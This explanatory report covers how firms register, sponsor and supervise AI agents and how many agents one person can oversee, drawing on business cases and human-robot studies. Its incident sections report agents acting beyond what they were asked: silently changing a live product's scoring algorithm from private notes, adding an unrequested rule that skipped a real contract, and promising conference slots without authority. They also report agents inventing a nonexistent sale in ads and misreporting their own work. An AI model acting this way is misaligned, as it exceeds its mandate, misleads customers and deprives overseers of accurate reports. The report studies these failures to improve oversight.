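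### How Microsoft registers an agent

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. It named "who owns each agent" as one of the questions raised by that scale. Not all of these agents need a supervisor, because the registry includes agents supplied by Microsoft and its partners, as well as some unpublished drafts. The number per company is still very large. Simform, a software consultancy, reports that two months after the launch there were nearly 40 million agents across tens of thousands of companies, an average of between 400 and 4,000 each.

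For an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, registration works like this:

1. An employee starts to build the agent. Copilot Studio immediately creates an identity for it in Entra, before anybody has reviewed or published it. Simform reports that this has been compulsory for new agents since July 2026.
2. The identity takes its first permissions from a "blueprint", a template that many agents can share.
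3. Entra records a sponsor. This is normally the employee who made the agent, unless that person names somebody else. If a program creates an agent with no user involved, the program has to name a person or group.
4. The agent appears in the Agent 365 registry and starts to send data about its activity, as Microsoft describes.
5. If the agent needs further access, the sponsor can request a bundle of permissions for it, and so can the agent itself. The request goes to whichever approvers the firm has chosen. An administrator can also assign the bundle directly.

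Permissions granted in the last step can have an end date. According to Microsoft, the sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and may ask for an extension, but the agent loses the access if the sponsor does nothing. This is a sensible default because a sponsor's inattention reduces the agent's access. It does not help with permissions that have no end date.

In the Agent 365 preview, an employee requested a type of agent from a catalogue and could create the agent only after an administrator approved the request. The agent then appeared on the organisation chart "under the creator's supervision". Copilot Studio assigns the identity and the sponsor first, and an administrator can then decide whether to publish the agent to the rest of the organisation. Both make the creator responsible by default. The creator probably understands the agent better than anyone else, but is not an independent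 check on it.

### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves the firm. According to the governance overview, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. In the setup instructions, however, the transfer is a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for employees who leave or change jobs.

Simform concludes that an agent passes to a departing employee's manager only if the firm has built a workflow to transfer it and the directory shows who that manager is. It imagines a finance manager who in March builds an agent to reconcile accounts and resigns in September, a few months after the head of the department left. The directory lists no manager to take over, so the agent keeps running under the former employee's name.

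Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* also describes the transfer as automatic, but its account is much less reassuring than the overview's. If the firm has not set up notifications, the agents pass to the manager silently and "no human actively knows they are now responsible". The agents keep their permissions. A firm would need to test its own system to find out which account is right. In both accounts, an unprepared firm ends up with a working agent that nobody knows they should be looking after.

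Microsoft has begun to add safeguards. Daily.Entra.News lists preview policies that can require sponsors to reconfirm their role periodically, or require an agent to have a minimum number of sponsors. Another policy, which administrators have to enable, notifies owners when an agent has been idle for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. That should remove abandoned experiments, but it would not flag the finance manager's agent, which is never idle for 60 days if it reconciles the accounts every month.

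Agents made with Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, fall outside this arrangement because they do not use Entra's agent identities. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) describes a rule that finds such agents whose owners have left and reassigns them in bulk to the former owners' managers. The rule replaces missing owners quickly, but when an employee who built many agents leaves, their manager could inherit dozens of unfamiliar agents at once.

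### Being listed and doing the work

Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) describes sponsors as "a critical attribution mechanism". The sponsor record lets an administrator find out who is responsible for an agent, or which agents a person is responsible for. This is useful after something has gone wrong, and when a firm wants to retire old agents. But none of a sponsor's listed duties involves reading the agent's routine work, so a firm could have a sponsor for every agent and still have nobody who checks what the agents produce.

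Responsibility can also become diluted. An agent can have as many as 100 sponsors, and when a group is the sponsor, every member has a sponsor's powers. Others can then cover when someone is on holiday or resigns, but each person can easily assume that someone else is paying attention.

In its advice on managing agents at scale, Microsoft writes that governance "must be automated, scalable, and policy-driven" and that every agent needs a human sponsor. The bank BNY, which launched its first "digital employee" in 2025, has a similar policy. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Ferrazzi and Smith that the bank monitors these agents continuously while "accountability always remains with our people". It is unclear from her quoted remarks whether employees read the agents' work or software looks for anomalies.

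Better evidence of supervision would be the hours people spend on review, the share of outputs they open and how often they correct something. Microsoft's 2026 report comes close to this when it says firms must settle who reviews agents' performance and who may change the workflows that agents run, but its survey asked about attitudes and practices. Of the AI users who responded, 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer. That is encouraging, but people may describe their own habits too favorably.

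The survey also identified a group of advanced users, 16% of the sample, who build systems of several agents and regularly redesign their work around AI. Of this group, 25% said their organisation had documented, repeatable agent workflows, quality standards and handoffs to humans, compared with 14% of other respondents. Written procedures are closer to supervision than a name in a directory, but they do not show that anybody follows them.

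### Surveys of the human-agent ratio

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed that firms track a "human-agent ratio", the inverse of the supervision ratio. A firm would work out how many agents it needs for each role or task and how many humans are needed to guide them. Having too few agents per person wastes capacity, while having too many leaves people unable to exercise judgement over what the agents do. Microsoft says the right balance depends on the task.

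The figures that Microsoft and others have published on the subject measure something else:

| Source | Sample | What it asked or counted | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Leaders and employees among 31,000 workers in 31 countries | Could managing agents become part of your job or your team's within five years? | 36% of leaders and 21% of employees said yes | Forecast |
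| Microsoft, 2025 | Managers in the same survey | Are you considering hiring someone to lead teams of people and agents? | 28% said yes | Possible plan |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Usage data from Microsoft 365, March 2025 to March 2026 | Agents active in a 28-day period | 15 times as many as a year earlier | Measured |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Daily users of Codex at OpenAI | Hours of agent work per user per day | More than 60 for the heaviest 1% | Measured |
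| Gartner | Chief human resources officers | Are managers more overwhelmed than ever? | 75% said yes | Opinion |

None of these figures is a ratio of agents to supervisors. The 15-fold growth would imply a steep rise in that ratio if the number of supervisors had stayed the same, but many of the new agents may belong to firms or employees who had none before. An agent also counts as active if somebody uses it on just one day in the period. OpenAI's figure comes from actual use and describes individual people, but it covers only the heaviest users at one AI company and counts hours rather than agents.

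Leaders were ahead of employees in the 2025 survey, and Microsoft suggests this is because they feel the pressure to adopt AI first. The gap may matter for supervision, because if employees end up directing agents in their daily work, many will become supervisors without having expected it. The 2026 survey covered 20,000 people in ten countries and screened out anyone who never uses AI at work, so the two years' samples are not directly comparable.

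Gartner doubts that counting the agents under each manager is enough. It recommends that firms assess a manager's "span of complexity", which depends on how many agents are operating, how autonomous they are and how closely their work is tied to business risk. This is a fair objection to using a single ratio of agents to managers, since ten agents that summarise meetings may need less attention than one that issues refunds. A ratio for a particular task would still be useful, and firms could calculate one from records they already keep.

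### The human comparison

The average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly twice as many as in 2013, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees per manager, roughly double what people once considered the practical limit. These figures cover managers of people in many kinds of work, so they are only a loose guide to how many agents one person could handle. A manager with 12 employees constantly relies on their ability to notice a problem themselves, ask a colleague about it or refuse an instruction that makes no sense.

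Call centres are a closer comparison because humans and agents can do almost identical work there. A team leader in a call centre typically listens to a sample of calls, coaches the people who took them, steps in on difficult calls, and arranges shifts and cover for absences. If agents take the calls, the team leader no longer has to arrange shifts or cover, and probably spends more of the day on difficult calls once agents handle the easy ones.

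Team leaders also still need to check a sample of calls, but the same size of sample can cover more agents than human workers. If a worker makes a particular mistake in 3% of calls, a team leader would have to check 99 of that worker's calls, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of hearing the mistake at least once. For 12 workers with different habits, that means 1,188 calls. Twelve copies of one agent that share the same model and instructions, and take the same mix of calls, are likely to make the same mistakes, so 99 calls across all of them could be enough. However, this only finds recurring mistakes that the team leader recognises, and it does not protect the customers whose calls nobody checked.

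Coaching changes the most when the worker is an agent. Lichtenberg reports that coaching is among the first things to suffer when managers supervise too many people. The equivalent for an agent is rewriting its instructions, which affects every later conversation, whether the change is good or bad. The person responsible for the agent may not have the access to do this. In Microsoft's system, a sponsor who notices an agent repeating a mistake can disable it, but the sponsor role does not include the right to correct the agent's behavior.

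## What happened where agents took over workers' jobs?

Firms that replace workers with agents usually announce how many jobs the agents cover and how much money they save, but say less about who checks the agents' work. Nearly all the figures in this table come from the firms. Two of those firms have a commercial interest in agents. Salesforce sells them, and it sponsors SaaStr, which publishes advice and runs conferences for software companies.

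| Employer and job | Workers before | Agents and their price | People left | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, customer service | About 3,000, employed by contractors | A chatbot built on OpenAI's technology | A little over 2,000 in 2024 | Chief executive |
| Salesforce, customer support | About 9,000 | Agentforce, its own product | About 5,000 in 2025 | Chief executive |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, phone service | 45 in the jobs due to go | A voice bot | The bank reversed the cuts | The bank and a union |
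| SaaStr, sales and marketing | About 20 | More than 20 agents, at over $500,000 a year including management time | 3 | The company |
| An online shop in Chengdu, China | 3 employees and the owner | 4 agents, at about 4,000 yuan (roughly $600) a month | The owner | The owner |

The workers who remain at Klarna and Salesforce mostly answer customers, and the figures do not show how many of them supervise agents. Only the two smallest firms give enough detail to calculate a supervision ratio.

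### Klarna and the remaining third

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched its chatbot in early 2024. The chatbot handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the chatbot was doing the work of about 700 full-time staff. Klarna had needed 3,000 contract workers on average and now needed a little more than 2,000.

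The chatbot took two-thirds of the chats but replaced only about 23% of the workers (700 of 3,000). Some of the 3,000 may have handled phone calls or emails, but the main reason is probably that the chatbot took the quick questions and left the human workers with the cases that take longer. Siemiatkowski has since given "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical example of a quick question.

Klarna estimated its 2024 savings at $40 million. Siemiatkowski described this as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its contractors and what it now expected to pay them, so the figure seems to leave out the cost of running and checking the chatbot. He said Klarna monitored the chatbot "very closely" and wanted it to make fewer and less severe mistakes than people do, but he did not say how many people did the monitoring.

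In May 2025 Klarna started recruiting human staff again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. He disputed the many headlines that treated the hiring as the failure of the whole project. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports his view that Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, so Klarna mainly changed who handled the rest.

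Klarna's new workers choose their own hours, like Uber drivers. The company first looked for students, professionals and entrepreneurs, and by February 2026 it was recruiting its own customers. A spokesperson said the job would include "real-time product feedback", which could be useful supervision because these workers see the cases the chatbot couldn't handle. But someone who logs in for a few hours a week may not notice that the chatbot keeps making the same mistake.

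Klarna's financial results are better than the reversal suggests. Its service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, CX Dive reports from company figures. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski claimed that the agent was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. But customer service and operations cost $50 million in the same quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", citing customers' complaints about generic answers. The rise in cost only weakly supports that view, because revenue grew by 26% to $903 million over the same year, and service and operations fell slightly as a share of revenue, from about 5.9% to 5.5%.

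Accounts also differ on what happened to the workers. CX Dive wrote in 2025 that Klarna had laid people off. Siemiatkowski says the contractors moved the workers to other work and nobody lost their job. Klarna's own workforce, which is separate, has shrunk from 7,000 to 3,000, and he expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a podcast Klarna would do this through natural attrition of about 20% a year.

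### Salesforce's own support desk

Salesforce put Agentforce on its support website in early 2025. That September its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said agents had handled 1.5 million inquiries there in nine months while customer satisfaction held steady, according to HR Dive. He had cut the support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because, he said, "I need less heads" (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*).

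By late April 2026, the agents' total had grown to 2.6 million conversations, of which they resolved 63%, according to Engage Evolution's *Salesforce Flips the Support Script* (2026), a marketing blog that cites Salesforce's newsroom. In the roughly 960,000 unresolved conversations, some customers will have reached a person and others will have given up, but the resolution rate doesn't show how many did each.

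With its results for the quarter that ended in April, Salesforce reported four million inquiries in 15 months, and Benioff said agents now handled twice the volume that people did. The total, given in CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*, includes inquiries by phone as well as through the website. That may be why it is so much higher than the blog's total, though the two may also define an inquiry differently.

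Salesforce uses its own product, so there is no purchase price to compare with the savings. At Agentforce's launch price of $2 per conversation, 2.6 million conversations would have cost an outside buyer $5.2 million, or $1,300 for each of the 4,000 positions. A buyer with savings on that scale would have far more reason to worry about whether the remaining staff could cope than about the agent's price.

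Who supervises the agents is less clear. Benioff said people and agents worked together under an "omnichannel supervisor". Omni-Channel is also the name of Salesforce's software for distributing cases among staff, so he may have meant a person, a product or a person using it. Salesforce has moved some former support engineers into other jobs, including product development and contract renewals. One of them now tells product planners what support engineers learn from customers. She still uses some of her support experience, but she no longer sees the agents' daily answers.

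### A bank that counted too early

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which the bank said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union, the Finance Sector Union, took the bank to the workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, conceding that the jobs were not redundant.

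If the union's account is right, the bank lost supervision as well as capacity, because a team leader who is answering calls can't listen to a sample of other people's calls or the bot's. A count of the bank's supervisors would not show this loss.

BNY, an American bank, has given agents narrower work. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the bank's "digital employees" had their own logins and human managers, and did jobs such as fixing weaknesses in code and validating payment instructions. An agent with a single task like these is easier to check than a bot that takes any call, because its manager knows what a correct result looks like.

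### Three people and twenty agents

SaaStr has published more about supervising its agents than any of the larger firms. It began replacing sales staff with agents after two salespeople left. It had about 30 agents at its peak, then cut back to about 20 because agents with overlapping jobs gave conflicting answers. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, and its chief AI officer, Amelia Lerutte, do most of the supervision. That is about ten agents per person, though they work with only about six of the agents every day.

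SaaStr says two of the agents replaced five junior and mid-level roles, including a marketing analyst and a sponsor relations manager. "10K", the AI vice president of marketing, tracks sales, prepares newsletters and advertisements, and issues invoices. "QBee", the AI vice president of customer success, looks after about 150 sponsors. When Lemkin and Lerutte first looked up what the two cost to run, the month's bill was $257, about $80 for 10K and $175 for QBee.

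The bill is low because 95% of the calls to AI models went to GPT-4o-mini, which is small and cheap, and because most of the work is fetching data from other programs. SaaStr estimates $500 to $800 a month when a share of those programs' costs is included. A later SaaStr post gives the $257 as the cost of 10K alone, which is probably a mistake.

Either figure is small beside the cost of the whole operation, which SaaStr puts at more than $500,000 a year for tools, platforms and management time. The $257 comes to about $3,100 a year, less than 1% of that. SaaStr does not say how much of the rest is management time, but its posts do record the hours:

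| Date | Agents | Time spent managing them | Weekly time per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | 30 minutes a day, for two people combined | 50 minutes |
| Early 2026 | More than 20 | 15 to 20 hours a week for each of two people | Up to 2 hours |
| August 2026 | More than 20 | 8 hours a day for each of two people | Up to 4 hours |

The last column assumes a five-day week and, in the later rows, 20 agents. For comparison, SaaStr estimates that managing a human sales representative took four to six hours a week. At the $9,000 monthly salary in the earlier cost model, two people working full-time on 20 agents would cost $900 per agent per month. 10K and QBee cost an average of about $129 each to run.

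The early-2026 hours come from SaaStr's *From 1 AI Agent to 20+*, which describes them as time spent checking replies, looking for invented facts and adjusting the agents. The August 2026 figure covers much more. In *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte*, Lemkin describes a day when Lerutte spent about an hour on routine checks, such as revenue, email results and whether the automations were running. She spent the other seven hours on what began as a one-hour job to redirect some web forms. The agent criticised the forms' pages and proposed improvements, which she worked through with it.

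Eight hours is therefore the time two people spend working with agents, and supervision in the narrower sense may take far less. But the new work competes with checking for their time. Lemkin says that when agents make decisions instead of only carrying out tasks, somebody has to form an opinion on each decision rather than just check the tasks. He describes himself and Lerutte as "at our limit".

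SaaStr now checks some of its agents' work less closely. People read one sales agent's first 1,000 emails, then switched to spot checks of 20 to 30 minutes a day. SaaStr supervised 10K's invoicing for three deals, stopped from the fourth, and has found one incorrect invoice since. Three deals is a short trial, because an agent that got one invoice in ten wrong would still have a 73% chance of getting three in a row right.

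SaaStr has deliberately kept people involved in a few tasks. A human must press the button before an advertisement or newsletter segment goes live, the largest sponsors have a human contact, and a customer who is ready to buy hears from a person within a minute. Elsewhere it relies on rules. One agent had started offering people speaking slots at SaaStr's conference, which it had no authority to do. Salesforce, whose software runs SaaStr's outreach agent, says the outreach agent's instructions now forbid such promises and that fixed rules, rather than the agent's judgement, trigger some escalations.

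SaaStr reports that its annual revenue growth went from −19% to +47%, and that in eight months agents brought in $2.4 million of sales in which they had made the first contact. SaaStr kept up its usual marketing during that time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth is due to the agents. The company also admits that the agents' job titles overstate what they do. When Lemkin told 10K to write its own job description, it listed the analyst's and coordinator's work but not strategy, hiring or crisis response, and Lemkin agreed with it.

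### Agents that fill a vacancy

A small business in Chengdu handed its workers' jobs to AI without dismissing anyone. Its owner, who goes by Lei Zi, told his story in TMTPost's June 2026 article *花钱雇AI当同事，我的生意怎么样了？* ("I paid to hire AI as colleagues. How is my business doing?"). He sells smart-home accessories to North America and used to employ a designer, an operations manager and a customer-service worker for nearly 50,000 yuan a month. When the operations manager resigned in May 2025, Lei Zi tried Anthropic's Claude as a stopgap while he looked for a successor. He stopped looking when he saw the product descriptions Claude wrote. The other two workers had left by early 2026.

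He now pays about 4,000 yuan a month, roughly 8% of the old wage bill, for four tools he calls "digital employees". Claude writes the text. Intercom's Fin answers customers and passes complicated cases to him. The coding tool Cursor builds web pages and price trackers, and an automated system manages the advertising by rules he wrote. For example, it cuts an advertisement's budget if sales stay below 2.5 times the spending for 48 hours, and raises it if sales exceed four times the spending. He says he works six to seven hours a day, half as much as before.

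Some jobs disappear before anyone is hired to do them. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen and Mohen, 2026) describes a firm that planned to hire several junior marketing staff at about $60,000 each. It instead hired one person, at much higher pay, who uses AI to design marketing material and build analytics software despite not being a programmer. In another example, three people who had never made a website used agents to build one in three days for a few hundred dollars in AI charges, after an agency had quoted $60,000. The paper describes the result as better than the agency's proposal, and it may well have been, but nobody on the team had the experience to notice faults that a web developer would look for, such as security holes.

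Replacing people with agents as they leave is kinder than laying them off, but it makes supervising the agents harder. The person who knows the job best has gone before the agent starts, so nobody can compare the two working side by side. Lei Zi seems aware of this, and he advises other owners to keep their own judgement sharp enough to tell when a reply or an advertisement is wrong.

### When nobody noticed

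He learned this in March 2026, when he did not read each ad in a batch that Claude had written for him to run on Facebook. One set advertised a limited-time half-price sale that did not exist, and the ads ran for two days before he found out.

The cause here was missing review, as Lei Zi's setup allowed an advertisement to run without anybody having read it. He had asked for the text, so the agent was not using access it shouldn't have had. Understaffing doesn't seem to explain the lapse either. Lei Zi was doing the work of four people, but he reports a short working day and blames his own laziness. He has since made it a rule to review everything that customers will see.

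Jason Lemkin of SaaStr had connected Claude Fable to his Google Drive to get a document. That didn't work, and he forgot to disconnect it. Claude was also connected to Replit, the platform on which SaaStr builds its software. It found a file of loose ideas called "Jason's Gems", treated them as instructions and changed the scoring algorithm in a live product that matches executives with employers. It didn't tell anyone. Lemkin found out only because a message that mentioned the file appeared while he was working in Replit.

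That was an access problem. Neither connection was dangerous alone, but together they let the model turn private notes into changes to a live product. It went unnoticed because the session left no record. Lemkin asked Claude for one and there was none, so a third or fourth supervisor reading the chats would have found nothing. He removed both connections and went back to copying text between the two programs by hand.

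In the same week, Fable added a rule to SaaStr's contract processing to skip documents that might not be sales contracts. Nobody had asked for the rule, and every document SaaStr signs there is a sales contract. The rule then skipped a real deal because its title lacked the words "SaaStr AI Annual". Lemkin noticed when the usual email about a closed deal did not arrive.

The agent's access to contracts could not be restricted because it needed them to do its job. The workflow was poorly designed because it let an agent change its own rules without approval and skip a contract without an alert. Staffing may have contributed, since the error happened during a busy migration to new marketing software. The error came to light when an expected email did not arrive, but a simple automatic comparison of signed contracts with invoices would have found it sooner.

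A faster failure shows the limits of requiring human approval. Minutes before he and Lerutte went on stage at their conference, they asked 10K to email more than 1,000 founders and investors about a brunch. It prepared the list, corrected a mistake in it, asked for approval and then sent the message from an address that SaaStr had banned for years, even though the ban was in its written rules. A hurried check from the back of a car was unlikely to catch this. Blocking the address in the email system would have prevented the mistake. SaaStr similarly concluded that irreversible actions need a hard stop that doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

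People miss things too. When SaaStr connected 10K to its accounts, the agent found two customers who were each still paying $300 a month for a product the company had stopped supporting six years earlier. No employee had noticed, and by then the customers had paid around $43,000 between them.

### Are agents drop-in replacements yet?

These cases are weak evidence of whether an agent can replace a worker outright, because each firm chose which tasks to hand over and what to report. Two measurements from November 2026 are better evidence.

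The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Claude model, Opus 5.5, so performance depends heavily on the choice of model.

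This is very fast progress, but it does not yet reduce the number of projects somebody has to check. If a firm gives Fable 100 such projects, about 41 will be good enough, but the firm won't know in advance which ones. If a reviewer checks all 100, accepts every good one and catches 60% of the bad ones, as in the earlier cost model, the reviewer will accept about 65 projects, and more than a third of those will be below standard.

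To bring that down to one in 20, the reviewer would need to catch about 96% of the bad projects. With the best agent of October 2025, the reviewer would have needed to catch 99.9%, which in practice means redoing the work. If agents reached 90% on the index, catching 53% would be enough. So a firm needs a very good reviewer today but could use a less careful one as agents improve. The reviews would also take longer than the five minutes or so that the cost model allowed for each, because nobody can judge an architectural drawing or an animated film in that time.

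A project that fails the index's test may still be a useful draft that a professional can finish in an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded work in more detail in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model fully met the standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

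An average of 82% with no complete success suggests work that is mostly right but never quite finished. An employer still needs an employee to check all of it to find the part that needs fixing. This could still save a lot of time, because the model does most of the work and the employee's job becomes closer to an editor's.

Agents do better in narrow jobs. Salesforce's 63% is a resolution rate for support questions, many of them routine, and isn't comparable with either test. SaaStr's most reliable agent only writes to potential customers whom the sales team never followed up with, and it had not failed by the time SaaStr described it. According to SaaStr, "Every agent that has embarrassed us had a broad mandate." A drop-in replacement for a worker would need a broad mandate, because a worker's role includes whatever comes up.

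Agents can misjudge their own work, which is a problem for firms that hope to have them do the checking as well. SaaStr recommends having an independent program score an agent's work after every change, because on one 11-hour day an agent's reports on its own work were wrong four times. SaaStr also says that checking now takes longer than building. This is plausible because building has become so quick: in an account published by the investor Tunguz, one engineer at the software company Vercel spent 25 to 30% of his working time building an agent that handles sales leads. Epoch found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by humans, so a model used as a reviewer may approve the kind of work that Epoch's staff would have sent back.

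## How many agents can one person supervise?

At SaaStr, two people who supervised about 20 agents between them felt they were at their limit. Robotics researchers have tried to predict such limits since the early 2000s. Their formula is a good starting point for AI agents, although several of its assumptions don't hold for office work.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. The fan-out is roughly:

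NT/IT + 1

Suppose an agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of help. During those 20 minutes, its supervisor can help five other agents for four minutes each, so one person can supervise six agents.

The measures come from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and the version above comes from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005). Crandall and colleagues point out that a stricter standard of performance shortens the neglect time. If better work required the supervisor to step in after 12 minutes instead of 20, the fan-out would fall from six to four. They also extend the idea to mixed teams, in which each machine must be able to run for as long as the supervisor needs to help all the others. Five of the agents above need 20 minutes of help in total, so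 an agent that can run for only ten minutes couldn't be the sixth.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people each had 18 robots in races with cash prizes, and the study measured how many robots were moving on average. The average was 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With the route-planning robots in a maze with fewer obstacles, it rose to 9.1. The controls were the same each time, so the differences came from the robots and the task.

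Making the robots faster reduced the fan-out, because they ran into trouble sooner. For one type, a fivefold increase in speed cut it from 4.4 to 1.6. If the agent in the example worked twice as fast, it would need help after ten minutes, and one person could handle only 3.5 of them. Total output would stay the same, because the supervisor could still help only 15 times an hour and each agent would do the same amount of work before it needed help. A firm whose supervisors are fully occupied can therefore increase output with agents that do more work before they need help, but not with agents that only work faster.

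Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone until they got stuck. This method overestimated neglect time, because people who didn't trust the robots gave them shorter goals and often redirected them early. A vendor's claim that an agent can work alone for two hours has the same weakness, because if its supervisor checks on it every 20 minutes, the neglect time is 20 minutes.

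### The cost of waiting

A machine that needs help may have to wait because its operator is busy or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If waiting and regaining context add four minutes to each intervention in the example, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, so one person can supervise three agents instead of six.

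Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had some pilot or military training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds on average, and a drone waited 35 seconds when its operator was busy with another. When the operator hadn't noticed the problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

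The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the most automated software, which let drones arm and fire unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard for AI agents could cause the same problem. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

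Even without any waiting, six agents would keep the supervisor in the example busy all day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would take up 67% of the supervisor's time and five 83%, so four is a more sensible limit. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

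People's estimates of their own capacity are harder to interpret, because people can be confident about their supervision while missing a lot. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators estimated after the experiment that they could manage 7.5 drones with advisory software and 6.8 without it.

### Faults that raise no alarm

The formula assumes that somebody can tell when a machine's performance has dropped. Anyone watching the screen can see a drone circling aimlessly, but a refund for the wrong amount looks much like a correct one.

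In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice faults in code written by an agent. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, 79% of their ratings of confidence in the result were four or five out of five.

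Each person was supervising a single agent, so a lower supervision ratio could not have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

In the earlier cost model, a supervisor who catches 60% of errors is worth hiring if a missed error costs at least $250. At a catch rate of 39%, that threshold would rise to about $380.

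Participants who found the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Still, if an agent runs for 20 minutes between reviews, the fan-out is 4.4 at the shorter time and 2.9 at the longer. A firm that timed its supervisors without checking what they missed would assign each one too many agents.

People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest how automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less as it appears to work reliably, might develop when an agent rarely fails visibly.

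### Can a better display help?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents' errors easier to find. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem was due to divided attention.

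The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The flowchart may also have contributed, because it makes the steps prominent, and several people who accepted a wrong answer said that the steps looked reasonable.

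For the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. The results were disappointing:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
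| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. The faster reviews would let a supervisor handle 6.2 agents that run for 20 minutes at a time, up from 5.4, according to the fan-out formula. But the supervisor would still miss almost half of the wrong answers, and would feel more confident about them.

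### When checking takes as long as the work

If an agent works for 20 minutes and its supervisor needs 20 minutes to check the result, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) is two. If the check takes 40 minutes, the fan-out is 1.5, and using the agent may save the supervisor no time over doing the work themselves.

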